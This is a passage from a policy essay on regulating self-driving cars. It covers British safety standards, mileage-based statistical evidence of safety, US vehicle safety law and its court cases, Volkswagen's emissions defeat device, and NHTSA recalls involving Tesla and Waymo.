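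One way to make the phrase "careful and competent driver" more precise is to tie it to an existing exam. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment that treats such a driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British officials have similarly adapted the framework driving examiners use into a set of behaviours for self-driving cars. Such a test could eventually become a safety threshold if the government published a pass mark and refused cars that fell below it.

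### A clean record of 275 million miles

One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected the idea, arguing that British trials were too small to show, in the short to medium term, whether a car met such a standard. It also said there was no easy benchmark, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics also become available only after the cars are driving, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

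The data problem is real, and Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out its size in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Suppose that a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Over 100 million miles it should expect about one death, but it has a 34% chance of having none, so a clean record at that distance is weak evidence. Over 200 million miles the chance of a lucky clean record falls to 11%. To have 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than humans, that chance has to fall to 5%:

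(1 − 0.0000000109)^miles = 0.05, which gives about 275 million miles.

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has shown only that it is probably no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet is in fact 20% better than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that it is better.

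A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate could also fail the test, because it would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

The same calculation gives a higher figure for Britain, around 560 million miles, because its roads are safer than America's. Britain had 1,711 road deaths in 2022 over roughly 320 billion miles of traffic, or about 0.53 per 100 million miles. By late September 2026, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had cleared modifications for up to 15 self-driving taxis, all with a human driver on board. If each of those cars covered 100 miles a day, they would need about a thousand years to drive 560 million miles.

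### What Waymo's record adds

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost that far in the United States. Its analysis up to June 2026, which Fortune reported that November, covers more than 270 million driverless miles. Human drivers at the national rate would have caused about three deaths over that distance. But the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. So 270 million miles is still too few to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

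Injury rates can be tested over far fewer miles than death rates. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so an injury-free record would be convincing after only 3.9 million miles. Any large fleet will have some injuries, but its record can still be convincing. At that rate, human drivers would injure around 208 people over 270 million miles, and luck would normally move the total by only about 15 either way. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A cut of that size would bring 208 down to about 37, far too big a drop for luck to explain.

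The British government relied on an earlier version of the same evidence. Its draft cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using data that Waymo supplied, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The main result has barely changed as the mileage has grown almost fivefold, although the later figure covers injury crashes of any severity rather than only serious ones.

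Fewer injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths, because many injuries come from low-speed bumps in town while deaths are concentrated in fast crashes. A car could be excellent at avoiding the bumps but only ordinary at avoiding the fast crashes. Waymo also compares itself mainly with the general population of drivers, whereas the British draft calls for a comparison with sober and attentive ones. The company did its driving in American cities, and the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, was not convinced that the results would carry over to London's complicated streets. For its report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the Assembly also heard from San Francisco's former transport director, Jeff Tumlin, who questioned the operators' safety claims.

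These are good reasons not to authorise a new company's car on Waymo's record, but weaker reasons for having no numerical limit at all. The government's objection that statistics arrive too late applies to the first decision, before the cars are on the road, but not to the yearly monitoring or to conditions that the transport secretary can attach to an authorisation. A fleet of 500 British taxis, each covering 100 miles a day, would drive about 18 million miles in a year. Human drivers with the American injury rate would injure 14 people over that distance, and a fleet as good as Waymo appears to be would injure two or three. A fleet only as safe as the average human driver would have less than a one in a thousand chance of doing that well by luck. A rule that such a fleet must stay below some injury rate or lose its authorisation would therefore be workable within a year or so of a large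 launch. The rule would need reliable British figures on how many people human drivers injure. The government admits that these figures are patchy locally, but considers the national trends sound.

The government does use numerical targets elsewhere. In January 2026 it set itself a target of cutting the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65% by 2035, though this is only a safety goal.

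### The UN regulation

Britain preferred an international standard, but this depended on a regulation that was still a draft when the consultation opened. Governments agree common vehicle rules at a United Nations forum in Geneva. A week before the forum voted on the regulation, the Department for Transport quoted the text as requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

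The regulation applies to companies more directly than section 2 of the British act does. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning set procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the company, and must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. An approval authority can refuse approval if the safety case is poor. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) emphasises another purpose, to stop countries from writing their own incompatible rules.

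Although the forum has adopted the text, participating countries can still block it. The United Nations (2026) formally received it on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough of them object within six months of its notice. That points to early 2027, when the British government also expected it to take effect.

British authorisation would come on top of type approval. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's guide *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport-technology industry association ITS UK, backed the draft as a sensible foundation. The standard is still a proposal, and Lightwood told Parliament that the government intends to put the final principles to a vote in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

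### Self-driving taxis with a driver

Britain allowed pilots before the full scheme was in place. A separate part of the act, in force since 15 May 2026, lets companies apply for permits to carry passengers with or without a driver. A national agency runs the permit scheme, but it cannot issue a permit in London unless TfL consents. The permit requirement is a form of premarket approval. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage.

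Uber and the British company Wayve launched a service in London on 3 September under the older law on private-hire cars. That law requires a licensed driver to sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the journey. The service began with 12 cars on an app with 45,000 other drivers, according to *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026). The government had promised driverless services by the spring.

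The companies could not legally have removed the driver without a permit, but it is unclear whether they would have done so if they could. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL had caused the delay by not producing its guidance, while Kersley found a more complicated explanation that included the limits of the technology. According to the London Assembly, TfL has still not given a date for that guidance. Applicants in London are therefore in much the same position as American AI developers, whose government has not published its framework.

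The London Assembly's transport committee recommended that, once the full scheme starts, TfL take over issuing and withdrawing permits and be able to cap the number of cars. The committee had heard about hesitant driving and awkward encounters with emergency services. It was also concerned about congestion and drivers' jobs, which the safety principles don't cover, so it could still object to a car that passes the national test.

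Companies are still preparing to operate in Britain. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) reports that Waymo plans a London service. The Chinese company Baidu has been testing cars with Lyft in the borough of Brent since July, with safety operators on board. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), Baidu and Lyft expect to carry the public in 2027 but have not said whether those cars will be driverless.

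## Measurable rules: vehicle standards and their tests

British law sets no figure for how safely a self-driving car must drive. American law took a different approach to cars in 1966, when the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required a federal agency, soon to become NHTSA, to write standards that a test could show a car had met or failed. Nearly sixty years of standards, lawsuits and crash data now make it possible to judge that approach.

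### The 1966 Act

The Act's safety goal is to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause. But Congress also required every standard to be "practicable", to "meet the need for motor vehicle safety" and to be "stated in objective terms". The current code, published on the government's document site govinfo, keeps all three requirements.

NHTSA must meet these conditions, and a carmaker can ask a court to strike down a standard that breaches them. A House committee explained that it wanted objective terms so that measurement alone could show whether a vehicle complied. "Practicable" covers both cost and what engineers can build. Standards generally govern performance rather than design, so NHTSA may specify how quickly a car must stop while the maker decides how to build the brakes.

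The Act relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA tests them after they go on sale. *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling on truck brakes, describes the sanctions of the time. A manufacturer that issued a false certificate could face civil fines of up to $800,000 and had to fix the vehicles at its own expense. If it had taken due care in its testing, it could avoid the fine but still had to make the repairs.

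### Passing Standard 208

Standard 208 governs how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. In today's main test, technicians belt two dummies the size of an average man into the front seats and crash the car head-on into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour. In another test, at 20 to 25 miles an hour, the dummies wear no belts, so the airbags have to protect them. Further tests use dummies the size of small women and children. Sensors in the average-man dummy must stay within these limits:

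| Part of the body | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Head | A head injury score of 700 |
| Neck | A combined score for bending, stretching and compression of 1.0 |
| Chest | A deceleration of 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity), apart from very brief peaks, and 63 mm of compression |
| Thigh | A force of 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a tonne |

The head injury score reflects the fact that a skull can survive a very hard blow if it is short enough. For any stretch of the crash,

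score = length of the stretch in seconds × (average deceleration in g)^2.5.

A computer calculates the score for every stretch of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the highest. If a dummy's head slows at an average of 70 g for 15 milliseconds, the score is about 615 and the car passes. Raising the average by 14%, to 80 g, raises the score by 40%, to about 859, and the car fails.

A car fails if any one reading exceeds its limit, however good the others are. Where the limit is 700, the difference in risk between scores of 699 and 701 is negligible, but a score of 701 can force the maker to recall every car of that model. The way the dummy is built therefore matters a great deal.

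### The dummy that was not objective

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts. Around 1970, only 20 to 30% of occupants wore lap belts, and 1 to 5% wore lap and shoulder belts together. NHTSA therefore rewrote the standard to require "passive" protection, which works without the occupant doing anything, for every seat by August 1975. Test dummies' readings had to stay within limits in a 30 mph barrier crash and a 20 mph side impact, and the dummies had to stay inside the car when it rolled over. Carmakers said that only airbags could meet the standard.

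Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers sued, arguing that NHTSA could not require technology still under development. The Sixth Circuit rejected that argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). It reasoned that if standards could require only what was already available, improvements would again depend on carmakers volunteering them, as they had before the Act. The court also found airbags practicable, noting that General Motors already planned to make passive protection standard on its 1975 models.

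The court ruled for the carmakers on the test dummy. It held that a test is objective only if it gives identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and if instruments rather than opinions decide the result. NHTSA had borrowed its dummy from an engineering society's specification, which allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible. The specification also defined the chest and head so loosely that two dummies could both meet it and give quite different readings. The society's own subcommittee had warned that the document was only a guide.

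NHTSA conceded that the dummy specification was only the best available. It promised a better one and said that, until then, it would not penalise a maker whose test results differed from its own because of the dummies. The court called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to judge whether the dummies had caused the difference. It told NHTSA to write a proper specification and to postpone the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after that.

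Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" only had to mean measurable, and that the Act allowed NHTSA to set the limits first and perfect the test equipment afterwards. He pointed out that the majority's definition would also invalidate the rollover test, in which a person looks to see whether an arm has come out of the car. His approach would probably have put airbags on the road sooner. It would also have exposed carmakers to recalls that depended on which dummy was used in the test, which seems a poor basis for self-certification.

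### Truck brakes that passed and then failed

The *Paccar* case concerned Standard 121, on trucks with air brakes. NHTSA first proposed requiring a truck travelling at 60 miles an hour to stop within 217 feet on a dry road, without leaving its lane or locking its wheels for more than a moment. It later increased the distance in steps to 293 feet. Even so, manufacturers had to fit much stronger front brakes and a new antilock device, a small computer on each axle that released the brake when a wheel began to lock.

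The standard took effect for trucks in March 1975, and the antilock devices worked badly. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Spot checks by General Motors and a large haulier found 48% to 65% of the antilock systems out of order. Some drivers disconnected the warning light, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses as they arrived. A truck with the new brakes and a broken antilock device could be more dangerous than an old one. More than a year after the standard took effect, NHTSA admitted that it had not tested any trucks for compliance.

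The court struck down the 60 mph stopping distances until NHTSA had better evidence that the systems were reliable in use. Unlike the loose dummy specification, the stopping distance was a precise threshold, but it applied to trucks on a test track, and the danger appeared after months on the road.

The court also ruled that the method for specifying the test surface was not practicable. NHTSA specified how slippery the track must be, using a number calculated for a tyre that nobody made any more. The court accepted that the method was objective, because the same surface would always give the same result. But real surfaces change with wear, so manufacturers could be sure of passing only if they tested on roads slicker than the rule required. NHTSA said that it used a stickier surface to leave them a margin, but the court ruled that informal assurances were not enough.

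NHTSA eventually required antilock brakes on large trucks, under a rule that applied to new tractor units from March 1997, almost 19 years after the ruling.

### Sixty notices about airbags

Passive restraints took nearly as long. While the requirement was pending, NHTSA let carmakers fit an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the front occupants had buckled up. Buyers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to comply. In 1976 the transportation secretary suspended the passive restraint requirement. He found the technology feasible but expected the public to resist it. His successor reinstated the requirement the next year, starting with large 1982 models, and NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The next administration cancelled the requirement in 1981, after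 NHTSA had published about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject.

NHTSA made its 1981 decision because it had come to think that the equipment carmakers planned to install might save few lives, even though it met the standard and would cost the industry around $1 billion. Carmakers could comply with either airbags or automatic seat belts, which wrapped around the occupant as the door closed. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Most of these belts would be detachable, a design NHTSA had approved at a manufacturer's request, so an annoyed owner could detach them and leave them off for good.

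In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), insurers won their Supreme Court challenge to the cancellation. The justices agreed unanimously that NHTSA should have considered the obvious alternative, which was to require airbags and stop accepting detachable belts. NHTSA had not discussed that option at all. Five of the nine also thought NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly, since an automatic belt stays in use until somebody detaches it. The ruling did not force NHTSA to keep the requirement, but it did require agencies to give good reasons for dropping a rule as well as for making one.

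The replacement rule, described in a Justice Department brief, phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986. The transportation secretary offered to cancel it if states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers then lobbied for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few qualified to cancel the rule. A 1991 statute required airbags in all new cars from September 1997.

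### Counting the lives saved

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated how many lives all this equipment had saved. He worked at NHTSA, which had been evaluating its standards since 1975. For each device, the agency's statisticians compared deaths in models built just before and just after carmakers added it. Kahane combined these results in a chain. Suppose 1,000 drivers die in a certain type of head-on crash in cars with 1960 technology.

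1. Steering columns that collapse on impact cut deaths by 12.1%, leaving 879.
2. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if everyone wears them, cut those by 42%, leaving 510.
3. Airbags cut those by 25.3%, leaving 381.

He then worked backwards from records of actual deaths. If 381 belted drivers died in this type of crash in cars with all three devices, he estimated that another 619 would have died without them. Across all crashes and devices, he estimated that 613,501 lives were saved from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012.

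Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% over the period. Kahane attributes a 56% cut in risk to vehicle technology and belt use. All other causes, including safer roads, better medicine, less drunk driving and a smaller share of young drivers, cut the remaining risk by 57%, so they contributed about as much as vehicle technology and belts. Together, the two cuts left 19% of the original rate (44% × 43%).

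The total is larger than the effect of the standards alone because it includes the effects of devices that carmakers fitted before a standard required them, and of some that no standard ever required.

| Equipment | Lives saved, 1960 to 2012 | Share | Role of the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% | Federal standard for fitting them, state laws for wearing them |
| Built-in equipment, such as steering columns, door locks and stability control | 231,039 | 38% | Mostly subject to standards, but often on sale earlier |
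| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 7% | Standard 208, then the 1991 statute |
| Child seats | 9,891 | 2% | Federal standard for the seats, state laws for using them |

More than half of the total therefore depended on what people did after they bought the car. The number of lives saved each year rose most steeply when states passed belt laws, from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988, largely because millions of people started wearing belts that had been in their cars for years. In 2012, when 86% of people wore belts, frontal airbags saved 2,930 lives, far fewer than the 12,000 a year that NHTSA had forecast for passive restraints when few people buckled up.

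For built-in equipment, the effect of a standard is harder to separate from carmakers' own improvements. Carmakers had generally improved their door locks in the 1960s, following industry standards that the federal standard later incorporated. Side curtains that inflate in a rollover were on sale from 2002, but the standard for them only began to apply with 2014 models. Stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was on sale before it became compulsory. In cases like these, a standard mainly forces the slowest companies to catch up and prevents any company from removing the device to save money.

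Voluntary adoption had saved few lives before the Act, however. In the eight years before the first standards took effect in January 1968, the equipment saved about 1,800 lives, partly because new cars take many years to replace old ones. Equipment installed in 1967 cars saved most of its lives in later years.

Kahane admits that his method requires a "leap of faith", because nobody can identify the people a belt saved. The order of the chain also affects which device gets the credit, though not the total. His model credits belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official estimate is 12,174. He notes that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people. The total of 613,501 is therefore approximate, but even with a large error, the number of lives saved would still be several hundred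 thousand.

### What the courts cost

A count of lives saved does not measure how many more a faster regulator would have saved. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the lawyers Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that NHTSA set out to force the industry to develop new technology, but had largely given up on that by the mid-1970s and turned to recalls instead. They largely blamed court review. Judges examined the evidence behind new rules in detail and sent back those with weak support, but they nearly always upheld recalls, which resembled the ordinary legal work of proving a fault. Mashaw and Harfst doubted that recalls saved many lives.

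Kahane's figures fit part of their account. Built-in equipment is credited with saving 231,000 lives, 122,000 of them through collapsible steering columns and better door locks, both from the 1960s. But older devices have had longer to save people, so this is weak evidence that later rulemaking was poor.

The airbag history fits Mashaw and Harfst's argument less well. The 1972 ruling delayed passive restraints, but NHTSA issued a better dummy specification in 1973, and in 1975 it postponed the deadline by only a year, to August 1976. Most of the ten further years of delay came from a transportation secretary who feared public resistance and an administration that wanted to help a struggling industry. In 1983 the Supreme Court stopped the rule from disappearing. Mashaw and Harfst could reply that the courts' main effect was on rules that cautious officials never proposed, which nobody can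 count.

The truck-brake ruling also shows that some delay is useful. NHTSA had required a new brake system across the industry after very little testing, and the court read the evidence as showing that the system had probably made some trucks more dangerous. Strict review caught that mistake, but Congress could have achieved the same thing more cheaply by funding NHTSA to test the brakes on working trucks before requiring them.

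### Volkswagen's software

The detachable belts legally met a standard while defeating its purpose. Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same in violation of the American law on air pollution. That law uses premarket approval, so a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. To get one, the carmaker runs a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust.

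Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise this test. On rollers, a car's steering wheel barely moves, and its speed follows the official pattern almost exactly. The software monitored the steering, speed, running time and air pressure, and ran the pollution controls fully when these matched a test. On the road it turned the controls down, which saved fuel or exhaust-cleaning fluid and reduced wear on parts. The EPA found emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal limit.

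EPA could not have caught Volkswagen's deception with the official test, however often it repeated the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, was mostly within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update the software. California's regulator tested again, found that the cars still exceeded the limit and refused to approve the next year's models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after selling the cars for about six years.

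Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. That came on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair nearly half a million cars. Two employees received prison sentences in the US.

That should deter others, but it could not have deterred Volkswagen, which designed the scheme around 2006. The obvious precedent then was a 1998 case against seven truck-engine makers that had used similar software on 1.3 million engines. They paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, about $64 an engine, and promised to spend much more on cleaner engines. A company that expected a penalty of that size, and doubted that anyone would look for the software, had little reason to fear enforcement.

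After the scandal, EPA told carmakers that it would add unpredictable tests, and the European Union began requiring tests on real roads. Both are harder to cheat and harder to repeat exactly. A published, fixed procedure lets a maker know in advance that its own result will match the regulator's, which is why the *Chrysler* court insisted on one. But it also lets a dishonest maker program its software to recognize the test. Unpredictable tests would be difficult to add to American vehicle safety standards, because the *Paccar* court held that manufacturers are entitled to test criteria they can rely on with certainty.

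### Cars without steering wheels

A fixed test is also designed for a particular kind of product. The US brake standard requires a pedal because every car in the 1960s had a human driver. A robotaxi with no pedal violates the standard even if it stops perfectly. But a car with a steering wheel, pedals and dangerous self-driving software can meet every federal standard, because none of them covers how a car drives. Legislators left that to state driving tests, which only people take. In Schauer's terms, the standards are both overinclusive and underinclusive.

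Waymo has mostly avoided the problem by adapting cars that already have steering wheels. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel has three options, and American companies have tried all of them.

NHTSA may exempt a limited number of vehicles from a standard if the maker shows that they are safe enough without it. Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reported in July that Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year, and at that rate 2,500 would be about three months of production. An exemption of this size suits a trial, during which NHTSA can watch a small fleet, but it is too small for large-scale production.

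Tesla declared that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or wing mirrors, complies with federal standards, and did not apply for an exemption. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026, the same week that Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin. Tesla had until 30 October to respond, and no outcome had emerged by early December. In the meantime, it started a service in Dallas and announced another for Miami. Because the Act relies on self-certification, Tesla can keep expanding during the investigation, though it risks having to recall the whole fleet.

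A company can also wait for NHTSA to change the standards. In 2022 NHTSA amended the crash-protection rules, including Standard 208, so that a seat without driving controls must protect its occupant as a passenger seat would. In September 2025 the Transportation Department announced further changes to standards on gear displays, wipers, defrosters and lights. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. By December NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, said that a final rule would come soon. Companies have been asking for these changes for years. Conventional carmakers also want changes, and in 2026 their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sent NHTSA a list of test procedures for conventional cars that it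 thinks should be replaced or repealed.

Removing the pedal requirement fixes the part of the problem where the rules cover too much. To address the part where they cover too little, NHTSA is developing its first standard for how well an automated car drives. It plans to put cars through traffic scenarios with large numbers of movable vehicles and pedestrians, and has already run pilot tests of junctions with several companies it has not named. It wants the final tests to be objective, practicable and repeatable.

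Those conditions are harder to meet in a driving test than in a crash test, because road users at a realistic junction react to the car, while a barrier behaves the same way every time. If NHTSA fixes every movement in advance, developers can tune their software to those scenarios and still handle real junctions badly. If it varies the movements, the same car may pass one day and fail the next, and a company facing a recall could cite the 1972 ruling about the dummy. To avoid both problems, NHTSA could publish the range of scenarios, run each car through hundreds chosen at random, and set the pass mark on the overall failure rate, which varies much less from day to day than the result of any single run.

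## Open standards: "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care"

Until NHTSA finishes its driving test, no federal standard stops a company from selling a car that drives badly. But the 1966 Act requires a maker to notify owners of any defect that "relates to motor vehicle safety", and it defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents. If a maker refuses, NHTSA can order the notice and, under a 1974 amendment, a free repair. Congress did not set a number for unreasonable risk, and in 1973 NHTSA declined to write a general definition of a safety defect. These terms got most of their meaning from a dispute about truck wheels.

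### The truck wheels

In September 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote to NHTSA's predecessor about an accident in which a General Motors pickup's wheel failed and someone was hurt. GM had fitted the same three-piece wheels to about 200,000 trucks between 1960 and 1965. It knew of 53 failures and blamed them on owners overloading the trucks. In October 1969 it offered free replacements for the roughly 50,000 trucks to which owners had added campers (living quarters mounted on the back) or other special bodies. The agency accepted the offer but kept investigating, and in November 1970 it ordered GM to notify the remaining owners too. GM fought the order in court.

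In such a case the judge hears the evidence afresh, and the government has to prove the defect. The first appeal over this part of the Act was the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975). The government argued that a large number of failures was a defect whatever had caused them, while GM argued that only failures within its own load limits should count. The court rejected both positions.

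They held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, which includes any misuse the maker should expect. Brakes that wear out with age don't count, and neither would wheels that collapsed because someone loaded the truck to 12,000 pounds. But some overloading was to be expected, and one of GM's own lawyers had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". The government also pointed out that a plate on every truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, when the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. A Chevrolet brochure showed one of the pickups carrying a camper and towing a motorboat.

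"Significant" has no fixed value either. It depends on how often the part fails, how often similar parts fail and how much safety depends on it. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503. Even the higher figure is only about one wheel in 540, but the court accepted that the number of failures was significant. Because a wheel should last as long as the truck, the government did not have to explain why each wheel had broken. GM had to prove that owners had grossly abused the wheels. Some owners had described carrying very heavy loads, so the court sent the question of abuse back for trial.

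As Kaplow's theory would predict, one expensive case settled points that later ones could reuse. The government did better in a later case about a steering part, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, where the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the government should have won without a trial. According to an agency staff memo published by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, carmakers wanted the agency to prove in every case that a threshold number of accidents, injuries or deaths had already happened and that more would follow. The staff wanted to treat some defects as dangerous in themselves.

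The wheels case also showed that enforcement was slow and penalties were small. More than six years after Nader's letter, the courts still had not decided whether GM had to notify the remaining owners. The largest civil penalty for ignoring the order was $400,000, or about $2 for each truck with the wheels. Congress doubled the cap in 1974 and has since raised it many times over. The duty to repair free of charge probably mattered more. According to a 1973 Senate report, 75% of owners responded to recalls when the maker paid for the repair, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay.

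### Half a billion recalled vehicles

Makers now recall tens of millions of vehicles a year. The figures below come from NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), which separates recalls the agency influenced from those makers began without its intervention.

| Year | Vehicle recalls | Vehicles (millions) | Recalls NHTSA influenced | Vehicles in those recalls (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
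| 2005 | 562 | 19.0 | 158 | 11.8 |
| 2010 | 647 | 19.7 | 120 | 5.4 |
| 2016 | 919 | 50.2 | 58 | 27.7 |
| 2022 | 932 | 31.0 | 18 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 891 | 29.3 | 102 | 14.8 |
| 2005 to 2025 | 14,968 | 546.2 | 1,944 | 215.6 |

NHTSA influenced only 13% of the recalls over those 21 years, but those recalls covered 39% of the vehicles. The average recall with agency involvement was more than four times the size of the average one without. This may be because makers fight hardest over the most expensive recalls, or because NHTSA focuses its limited staff on the biggest ones. It is harder to tell how much the law contributed to the other 87%, because makers that recall vehicles before an investigation may be trying to avoid one, but they also have lawsuits and their reputations to consider.

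The annual report also separates recalls for defects from recalls for failing a measurable standard. Defects account for 494 million of the 546 million vehicles, about nine-tenths. The measurable standards are still useful, because makers design their cars to pass the published tests. Few models therefore fail them, whereas a defect may only appear after years on the road.

Many owners never get the repair. The average completion rate was 61.5% for vehicles recalled in 2021 and 73.4% for those recalled in 2024.

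### Tesla's Autopilot

No federal standard specified how Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, should keep a driver's attention on the road, so NHTSA treated the system's way of doing this as a possible defect.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a staff review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, the staff could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten or more. Where the data showed how drivers had responded, 82% had braked in the last second or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA compared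 Tesla with rival systems and concluded that it was an outlier because it combined weak checks with a permissive system.

Inattentive driving, like overloading a pickup, is misuse that the maker should expect, and the investigators described the drivers' disengagement as "foreseeable". The staff therefore did not need to find a broken part.

On 12 December 2023, after more than two years of investigation, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to update their software. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), far more than the usual completion rate. It is much less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024 the agency opened a new inquiry, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 more crashes involving cars with the new software. Drivers had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse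 it. The following month, Fortune (2024) reported, investigators told Tesla that they could find no difference between the warnings before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, accused the company of doing as little as possible.

No threshold defined how attentive a driver had to be, so none defined an adequate fix either. The same problem arose with Waymo, which recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after the fix of 17 November 2025, so in 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into that remedy as well.

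NHTSA had also criticised the name "Autopilot" for inviting drivers to trust the system too much, but California got the name changed. In December 2025 a judge there found the name misleading under state law and ordered a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead gave Tesla 60 days to drop the term. Tesla complied, and in January it ended Autopilot in the US. The law may not have been its only reason, since Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) describes the change as a convenient pivot to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system.

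NHTSA's other Tesla investigations give some idea of how serious a risk must be before it acts. It closed an investigation into a feature that moves a parked car without a driver, because incidents were rare and minor, though Electrek notes that the agency said this was not a finding that no defect existed. It escalated another, into how Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility, after nine incidents that injured two people and killed one. More than 3 million cars could be affected. If the agency finds a defect there and Tesla declines to recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

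### California's permits

California can act faster than the federal government against driverless cars because their operators need the state's permission to use its roads. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Federal regulators penalized Cruise for its incomplete crash report almost a year later.

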